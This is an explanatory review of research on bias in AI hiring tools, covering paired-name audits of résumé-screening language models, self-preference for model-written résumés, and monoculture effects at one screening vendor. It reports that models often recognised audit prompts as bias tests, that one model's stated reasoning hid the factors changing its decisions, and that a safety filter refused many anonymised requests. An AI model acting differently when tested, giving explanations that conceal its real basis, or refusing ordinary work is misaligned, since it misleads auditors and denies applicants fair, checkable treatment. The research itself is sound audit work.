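None of these studies traced a model's default picture through to a measured difference in audience. Kaplan and colleagues came closest, but they chose the race and sex of their generated faces themselves. El Fraihi and colleagues used text that the models had written for a named group. Evidence supports each half of the chain separately, but the claim that they add up in a real campaign is still an inference.

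A direct test would start with plain requests in a finished advertising tool, such as "an engineer at work", and keep every picture it returned. The tester would run three sets of advertisements at the same time, with the same text, budget and balanced pool of users:

- The first set would use the tool's pictures unchanged.
- The second would use pictures from prompts that state race and sex, in proportions that match a chosen benchmark.
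- The third would show the workplace with nobody in it, to measure how the job alone affects the audience.

The difference in audience between the first two sets would be the effect of the default. The tester would need to check that naming a race had not also changed the clothes or the background, because the SODA audit found that naming a group can change the look of a whole scene.

To detect a difference of 1.8 points in the Black share of the audience, with an 80 per cent chance of success and the usual 5 per cent significance level, each set would have to reach about

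$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.018^2} \approx 12{,}000 \text{ people}$$

The job advertisements in 2022 reached 18,356 people for $217, so at that rate two sets would cost less than $300. The true cost would be higher because everyone who sees a given picture responds to the same quirks in it, so the tester would need many pictures and probably several times as many people. A university or a large employer could still afford the test.

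Kaplan and colleagues' test would be harder to run on other platforms. They studied only Facebook because they lacked the targeting and reporting tools they needed elsewhere. A comparable test of Google Ads would probably need Google's help.

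## Language models that screen résumés

After an advertisement brings in applicants, a language model may influence whose résumé a recruiter looks at first, and so who gets an interview.

### From résumé to recommendation

A typical screening product parses each résumé into fields such as employers, dates and skills. A model then scores the candidate against the job description, or ranks several candidates, and the product turns the result into a recommendation.

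A résumé-screening tool can use a language model that wasn't trained for hiring. Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a tool shared by three recruiting products, JazzHR, Lever and Jobvite. When an application arrives, the tool anonymises the résumé and prompts a large language model to act as a recruiter and judge the candidate's fit. A bias in that model could reach the customers of all three products.

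Other vendors leave more to the recruiter. At Greenhouse, recruiters choose and weight the criteria that the Talent Matching feature uses. Greenhouse's *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency* says that the feature can't advance or reject anyone automatically. This protects applicants only if recruiters don't simply follow its advice. Some employers may not use a vendor at all. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen with unmodified general-purpose models, but business secrecy makes this hard to check.

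Some systems also use a language model to fill in sparse résumés before scoring them. The details it guesses are default outputs too, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that this step can turn plausible guesses into false evidence about a candidate's past.

### A paired test of fourteen models

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then counting the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts fourteen language models in the employer's place.

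Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager, consider one candidate and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. To test for gender bias, they compared 48,048 pairs, each with one man and one woman, on thirteen of the models.

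These are the results for seven of the models. A positive gap favours White-coded names or men, and an asterisk marks a gap small enough to be chance:

| Model | Year | "Yes" rate in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
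| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names, and the only one that favoured men. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black-coded names and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, ten of the twelve newer models favoured women and two showed no gap.

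To check whether a gap could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test. It ignores every pair in which both candidates got the same answer and looks only at the discordant pairs, in which one got a "yes" and the other a "no". If names had no systematic effect, these pairs should split about evenly. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White-coded candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-coded candidate in 443:

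$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

The 1 subtracted in the numerator is a small correction for using whole-number counts. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in one test in 20 and 10.8 in one in 1,000. Because the four pairs for each posting aren't fully independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

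The test shows a real racial gap, but not a large one. GPT-3.5-turbo selected about 92 per cent of White-coded candidates and 90 per cent of Black-coded ones, an impact ratio of about 0.98. In a well-known 2004 experiment on human employers, White-coded names got 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-coded names. None of the fourteen models has a race ratio below about 0.93. Even so, a gap of 2.12 points would mean about 21,000 fewer callbacks per million Black applicants. On gender, Claude 3 Haiku's ratio is about 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold, with men disadvantaged.

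A model's answers can depend on the name even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, about 7 per cent of the total, but 871 differed in one direction and 904 in the other. Either the names changed some decisions in both directions, or the model's answers varied for reasons unrelated to the names. McNemar's test can't distinguish between these explanations, and an applicant could lose an interview in either case.

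### A model update can reverse the bias

A vendor might have built a screener on GPT-3.5-turbo, then moved it to GPT-4o-mini and later to GPT-5.4-mini. Under the audit's prompt, the screener would have favoured White-coded names, then Black-coded names, then neither, with no change to the vendor's own software. An audit therefore applies only to the model version it tested.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias overcorrected at first and then improved. They didn't test this explanation, and their audit includes only one model from the older generation. Two audits from 2024 also found bias against Black-coded names. Bloomberg reported it in GPT's rankings of résumés, and Wilson and Caliskan found that models preferred White-associated names in 85 per cent of tests, as Webster (2025) recounts in *Fairness Is Not Enough*. But Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding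 models, which turn texts into numbers to find the closest matches, so their result isn't directly comparable. Factors other than release date also affect the gap, since Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, while the bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none.

Updates can happen without the vendor doing anything. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, lets customers set a deployment to move automatically to each new default version, and gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default. Customers can refuse automatic upgrades, but their deployment then stops working when the old version is retired.

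*Azure Open AI model update* (Chalaba, 2026), a question on Microsoft's forum, describes a deployment of the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, which was due to retire on 1 October 2026. This is presumably the version that Gao and colleagues audited in June. An employer that relied on their audit would have needed a new one in less than four months.

In *Building trust through transparency*, Greenhouse promises that no new version of Talent Matching goes live until it passes fairness and accuracy tests. Buyers of any screening product should ask whether such a promise also covers changes to third-party models the product uses. They should also record the exact model version, prompt and score threshold behind each audit, so they can repeat the audit before an update.

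### What a one-word answer and a name leave out

The audit's prompt gave the model the employer, job title, location and date, but no job description, and allowed only a yes or no answer. A real screener may produce a score, a written summary or a suggested salary, and bias in these outputs may not favor the same groups as bias in the yes or no answers.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied the candidate's apparent gender and ethnic group. Each model made estimates in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates were 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for the male versions. In Gao and colleagues'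 audit, however, GPT-4o-mini answered yes more often for women.

Part of the salary gap comes from how the résumés describe the candidates. The male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. Keita and colleagues then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. So the evidence that gender alone affects the estimate is weaker than the ten-out-of-ten result suggests.

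Names are also not the only clue to a candidate's background. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 60 Japanese-format résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the gap was significant in four of five models. Telling the models to ignore gender barely reduced the gap, while removing the name almost eliminated it. But the versions differed only in the name, so removing it left almost nothing to cause a gap. Removing names also led GPT-4o's safety filter to refuse 42 per cent of requests.

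Real applicants differ in more than their names, and their résumés contain many other clues to who they are. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had nine general models score about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, with names and contact details removed. They counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection. The models' lowest impact ratios for race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only one model reached 0.8.

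Unlike a paired test, these ratios compare candidates who weren't identical, so differences in experience may explain part of the gaps. The lowest ratio also compares only the groups selected most and least often. For GPT-4o, those were Asian and Native American candidates, while the selection rate for Black candidates was about 0.96 times that for White candidates. All the researchers worked for Eightfold, whose own hiring model scored 0.957 in the same comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, a name-swap test would have missed these gaps, so a deployer also needs selection rates from its own applicants.

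### Bias that appears with realistic context

A short prompt about an unnamed employer is easy to test but unlike most real uses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple hiring prompts that warned the model against discrimination. Four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points under these prompts. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, although the warnings remained.

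The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly, showing racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking them to reason step by step before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases probably weren't the cause.

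Language models that screen résumés can respond to signs of race other than names. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A tool that removes only names would leave these college affiliations in place.

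In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so reading its explanations didn't reveal the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internals. They compared a model's internal numbers for texts about, say, Black and White people, and found the direction in which the two sets differed. While the model read a résumé, they moved its position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

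$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the list of internal numbers, $u$ is the direction, $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position along it and $b$ is the midpoint. This usually cut the gap to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents a closed model can't use it.

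### When the test's design matters as much as the name

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found little demographic bias. The main test was fixed in advance, and none of the 36 planned tests for differences between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the data were consistent with no gap.

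When a model ranked four candidates of varying quality, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place. This was roughly twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be chance. Rewording the instructions had no measurable effect. The audit used minimal prompts and only twelve basic profiles for each field, so it doesn't rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found when prompts included company details.

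Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with showing otherwise identical candidates side by side. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, they did so every time, whether the candidates differed in the race their names suggested or only in their hobbies. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, their answers described a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. A product that needs a strict ranking can't accept ties, so an audit that allows them may test behaviour that never occurs in the product.

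Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, without allowing ties. Most models chose White men least often, though GPT-5's choices were close to even. The size of the gap depended on the job, and for a German-speaking sales role it shrank or reversed.

### Can the models pick the better candidate?

A screener that answers at random or says yes to everyone will pass a test of bias. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) found something close to this when it had nine models act as hiring managers. None of them rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate the same top rating. Webster audited eight chat platforms and found that some of those that looked unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience, which Webster calls an "illusion of neutrality".

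The difficulty in testing for merit is that people disagree about who the better candidate is. Castleman and colleagues avoided this by building pairs with a known answer. They began with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose. These are the shares of correct choices, with a range where results differed between résumés written by Claude and by Gemini:

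| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Llama 3.3 70B picked the stronger candidate in fewer than half of the closest pairs, but 94 per cent of its errors overall were refusals to choose. If that share also holds for the closest pairs, it picked the weaker candidate in only about 3 per cent of them. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right more often on these pairs but, under the same assumption, picked the weaker candidate more than 20 per cent of the time. A recruiter can review a case the model left undecided but may not notice a wrong choice.

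Newer and larger models did better, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones are probably more accurate. But accuracy was about 9 points lower on average on real résumés from an online forum. Close decisions are also likely to be common when hundreds of people apply for one job.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method in November to assess whether screeners are ready for use in India. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 Indian job descriptions, from software to surgery, and ran each résumé 20 times through four models that anyone can download. They compared six kinds of answer: yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

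Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, and yes-or-no answers reflected them worst. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. This is another reason to be wary of audits that record only a one-word answer. With checklists, the models reliably detected added qualifications, but the rate at which they detected missing ones ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

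When the models compared two candidates, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. For Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stronger candidate won less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so these results don't necessarily support Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. Vohra and Ravikiran instead found an advantage for the first place in the list, so a vendor can't correct for order without testing its own model. The vendor could run each comparison in both orders and have a person review the cases where the answers differ.

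Scores also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, and found 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a product shortlists everyone who scores above 60, replacing one model with the other could change how many people are shortlisted, even if both models rank the candidates identically.

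The Indian study found no significant effect of surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. Individual scores still varied widely. With two qualifications missing from the résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is associated with a protected group, and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy". Both had scored 85 with the full résumé. In other cases the protected-group surname scored higher. Roy and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples are evidence of unstable scoring, not of caste bias. The researchers recommend that employers run a small pilot for each job before relying on a model's scores.

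### Screeners that favour their own writing

Many applicants now write their résumés with the same models that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common, then had the same models judge the results. Most models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the study controlled for quality. For the major models, this preference ranged from 67 to 82 per cent on the study's measure.

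In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model that screened them were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The impact ratio for the candidates with human-written résumés would be between 0.81 and 0.63. The four-fifths rule doesn't cover the choice of writing tool. A test that swaps names on the same résumé can't detect this bias, because both copies have the same style.

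Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured résumés it had written over those written by Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o and Llama had no steady preference for their own. Telling the screener to ignore who wrote the résumé, or letting several models vote, reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63 per cent.

Newer evidence suggests that the effect is small when everyone uses AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models grade them from 1 to 10. When the graders saw only the letter, they gave the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.45 points more than average. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage for any model fell to 0.12 points.

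Self-preference was also modest once the CV was included. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini gave its own 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference. Strong candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderate ones on their CVs alone. The study included no human-written letters, so its results don't contradict the larger effect that Xu and colleagues found.

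Applicants whose letters came from small models, of the kind that run free on a laptop, fared worst in this study. Every grader gave these letters lower scores when it was given only the letter, and they still came last overall when the CV was included. In the worst pairing, strong candidates used a writing model that graders scored low and moderate candidates used one that graders scored high, and about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the writing tool. If many employers screened with the same model, the same applicants could lose out at each of them, but neither study followed applicants from one employer to the next.

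## One vendor screening for 156 employers

The best evidence on what happens to the same applicants at several employers comes from pymetrics, a company that scored people on how they played online games. Its results show what can happen when one vendor screens for many employers, a question that had been mostly theoretical. Pymetrics used conventional machine learning, not a generative model, so the results can't show how language models treat applicants.

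*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. Pymetrics supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it couldn't change or block the findings. The recruitment company Harver now owns the Pymetrics platform (General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*).

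### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For the client's job, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, using the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job and random profiles from its database for comparison. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

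On average, pymetrics recommended 58.2 per cent of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 41.8 per cent as rejected. They couldn't see the employers' final decisions, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all.

Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every new application in that time. A bad result therefore counted in a person's applications to other employers for most of a year. Some models were also shared, with 42 serving positions at more than one company. Few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the overlap in the data comes from different models using the same game results.

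### What theory predicted

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can end up worse off if they all switch to a shared ranking, even one more accurate than their own. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use a private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own ranking instead, it would judge the remaining candidates independently and might find someone the algorithm had underrated. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' private rankings, this independent judgment is worth more than the extra accuracy.

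As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where each firm gains by switching to it, whatever the other firm does. But a firm that switches also hurts its rival, because a more accurate first pick leaves weaker candidates behind. Just past that point, both firms switch and end up with worse hires, taken together, than if both had kept their private rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some shared algorithm has this effect for any level of private accuracy, under two conditions:

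- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either one is still better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

The loss can be very small. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each firm's private ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Both firms would choose the algorithm, and their two hires would be worth 4.47 in total on average, compared with 4.48 with private rankings and 5 with perfect rankings.

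Kleinberg and Raghavan were concerned with the quality of the people hired. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people turned away. Their "component-sharing hypothesis" is that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or an underlying model, will fail the same people more often. They measured this with a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{failure rate of system 1} \times \text{failure rate of system 2} \times \dots}$$

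A ratio of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In tests on credit and census records, models trained on the same records generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate records from the same source.

Results were mixed for shared foundation models, the general-purpose models that vendors adapt. On photographs of faces, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. On text, how much the failures overlapped depended on how the researchers had adapted the shared model. Two vendors that build on the same model may therefore pass on its errors to different degrees.

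### Adverse impact, position by position

In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues calculated impact ratios for all the applications together and then for each position separately:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applications recommended | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all applications pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
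| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled figures. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same result. But 82 of the 772 positions tested individually showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Positions outside those 772 had too few applicants of known race to test.

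Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so these figures include a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent. Without it, 17.6 per cent of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the results would trigger federal scrutiny. That figure counts all their applications to those positions, so it is not the share that the models wrongly turned down. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more applications would have been recommended, or about 7 per cent of all applications from Black applicants.

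### Why the total hides the gaps

Suppose three jobs each attract 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. All three jobs pass 60 per cent of the white applicants. Two of them also pass 60 per cent of the Black applicants, but the third passes only 42 per cent, a ratio of 0.7. The pooled ratio is

$$\frac{(0.60 + 0.60 + 0.42)/3}{0.60} = \frac{0.54}{0.60} = 0.9$$

The two fair jobs have diluted the third, and an auditor who saw only the total would find nothing wrong.

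Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out when results are pooled, as they did for image generators. At pymetrics, dilution probably mattered more than cancellation, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

Grouping the jobs by occupation can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but about one in six positions showed adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an overall ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

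Analysing race and sex together showed more adverse impact than analysing either alone. Few positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole, but 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group with the group that did best at that position. When there are more groups and each is smaller, one of them is more likely to do unusually well by chance.

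### What this means for an audit

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so an auditor of a shared vendor should calculate a ratio for each position as well as for the vendor as a whole. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

A check before release may not be enough. Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model during training, and an outside study that the company funded confirmed this for the seven models it inspected. The gaps still appeared among real applicants, possibly because the people who apply for a particular job differ from those on whom the vendor tested the model. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to the development process.

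Audits of single positions also need enough people. About 3.6 per cent of the applicants said they were Black and 14.2 per cent said they were white. An average position would therefore have roughly 86 Black and 342 white applicants of known race. With those numbers, and a selection rate near one half, a gap becomes statistically significant at about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{0.25\left(\tfrac{1}{86} + \tfrac{1}{342}\right)} \approx 0.12$$

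or 12 percentage points. If the position passes 58 per cent of its white applicants, that is a ratio of about 0.8. In a smaller position, a ratio of 0.7 could easily go undetected. The auditor could then pool the results of positions that use the same model, which would add applicants without mixing in other models.

About 60 per cent of the applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect complete records would show more positions with adverse impact and more people affected. The share of positions affected could be higher or lower.

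A vendor that finds gaps like these can correct them in stages. Among the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, a minority received most of the applications, so correcting the busiest ones first would help the most people.

### Systemic rejection

Systemic rejection means being rejected from every position one applies for. At pymetrics, this happened to 10 per cent of the people who applied to four positions and 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people. Of all applicants, 84 per cent applied just once.

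Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if employers decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared the observed rate with an independence baseline. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the baseline for someone who applies to $k$ positions is

$$P(\text{no recommendation}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

The study calculated the baseline from each position's actual rejection rate. If every position rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the baseline would be roughly 3 per cent for four applications and about 0.02 per cent for ten. The observed rates are far higher, and the study found an excess at every number of applications it tested.

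The researchers then looked for the same excess in the largest earlier experiment on hiring, in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The observed rates in that experiment closely matched the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so independent employers would probably agree about them more often.

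### Could the scores be alike for good reason?

Real differences between people could produce rates like those at pymetrics without any shared algorithm. Suppose employers decide independently, but one applicant in ten is a poor match for most jobs and faces a 90 per cent chance of rejection each time. The other nine face a 36.4 per cent chance. The average rejection rate is still about 41.8 per cent, but the share of people with no recommendation after ten applications is

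$$0.1 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.364^{10} \approx 0.035$$

That is 3.5 per cent, close to the 4 per cent in the study. For four applications, the same assumptions give about 8 per cent, compared with the observed 10. So the excess over the baseline is not enough to show that sharing a vendor caused the rejections. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance.

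People who apply many times may also differ from other applicants. Someone who gets a job after two applications usually stops, so a larger share of those who reach ten will be people whom employers keep turning down.

A simulation helps with some of these doubts. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them on its other models, which succeeded for 939 people on 495 models. The person with the fewest recommendations got 52, or about 11 per cent. So none of them was unsuitable for every job, and applying for different jobs could have helped those who were rejected for every position they sought.

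Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They linked each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced, which raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew random sets of these models and counted how many people failed every model in the set. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

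Because the simulation assigned applications at random, the excess can't come only from rejected people who kept applying. But it reused each applicant's game results for every model, so it can't show whether those results reflected a lasting trait or a poor performance that day. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter, so finding a job could take many more applications.

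Researchers might be able to tell the two explanations apart using Pymetrics' records. People who applied again after 330 days would have had to replay the games. If a person's results for two positions matched much less often when the person had replayed the games between applications than when both results came from the same gameplay, much of the excess would come from reusing a single measurement. If they matched almost as often, stable differences between people would be the better explanation.

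### The case for a single algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model in which a shared algorithm makes hiring worse.

Their main argument is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on who ranks the applicants. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top candidate.

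Hedden and Raghavan argue that if nothing is known about the algorithms, any given group is as likely to be shut out by 90 separate algorithms as by one shared algorithm. They accept that a shared algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group. Critics might reply that a shared algorithm is generally riskier, because 90 separate algorithms would all have to be biased in the same way to shut out a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can lose out under separate algorithms even if no firm ranks them last. For example, a candidate whom all 90 firms rank second can remain jobless if each firm hires a different favourite.

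They also see advantages in sharing an algorithm. Bias in a single algorithm is easier to find and remove than bias that arises from many algorithms interacting. A shared algorithm could also combine the information in the separate ones. In their simulations of hiring, firms picked better candidates when they all used the average of their estimates than when each used its own, but they picked the worst candidates when they all used one ordinary estimate.

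Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than the other objections. Employers that share an algorithm may never try the kinds of people it underrates, and so never discover the mistake. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate algorithms were better at finding good candidates over time than one ordinary shared algorithm. Combining the separate algorithms would fix much of this, but they doubt it would be practical.

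### Answers to the defence

Even if the number of jobs is fixed, the number that employers fill can vary. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of people. If they all interview the top scorers, they compete for the same few people and leave jobs empty. Suppose five firms interview a candidate who has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and all five would reach the same verdict. Each firm then has an 18 per cent chance of making the hire. A firm would have a much better chance with a candidate who is only 50 per cent likely to pass but whom no other firm interviews.

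Firms that took the competition into account would spread their interviews and fill many more jobs. With ten firms and very few interviews each, the gain could approach tenfold. But firms generally can't tell from their own records which candidates their rivals are interviewing, so the platform would have to tell them. Hedden and Raghavan mention this crowding as a small caveat, but judging by the model, its effect could be large when firms can hold only a few interviews.

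It also matters who goes without a job and for how long. It is worse for one person to be unemployed for ten months than for ten people to be unemployed for one month each, particularly because employers are less likely to interview people who have been out of work for a long time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. But Pymetrics' models used game results that stayed fixed for 330 days, so this reply doesn't apply to the one case with good data.

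*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) makes a different objection, based on bottlenecks, which are decision points that control access to many opportunities. It borrows the example of a society where people can succeed only by passing a test for warriors. Even if every child had equal training, the society would waste the talents of those suited to other work, and any flaw in the test would affect everyone. The number of warriors would be the same under any test, so the objection doesn't depend on how many people lose out.

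The pymetrics case partly supports Hedden and Raghavan's point about finding bias. One vendor held records from 156 employers, so researchers could see patterns that no single employer could have found. But they could do so only because pymetrics chose to share the data, and the company's own pooled analysis had missed the gaps. The point about the number of jobs doesn't excuse those gaps, because an employer can fill all its vacancies even if the screening unfairly recommends too few Black applicants.

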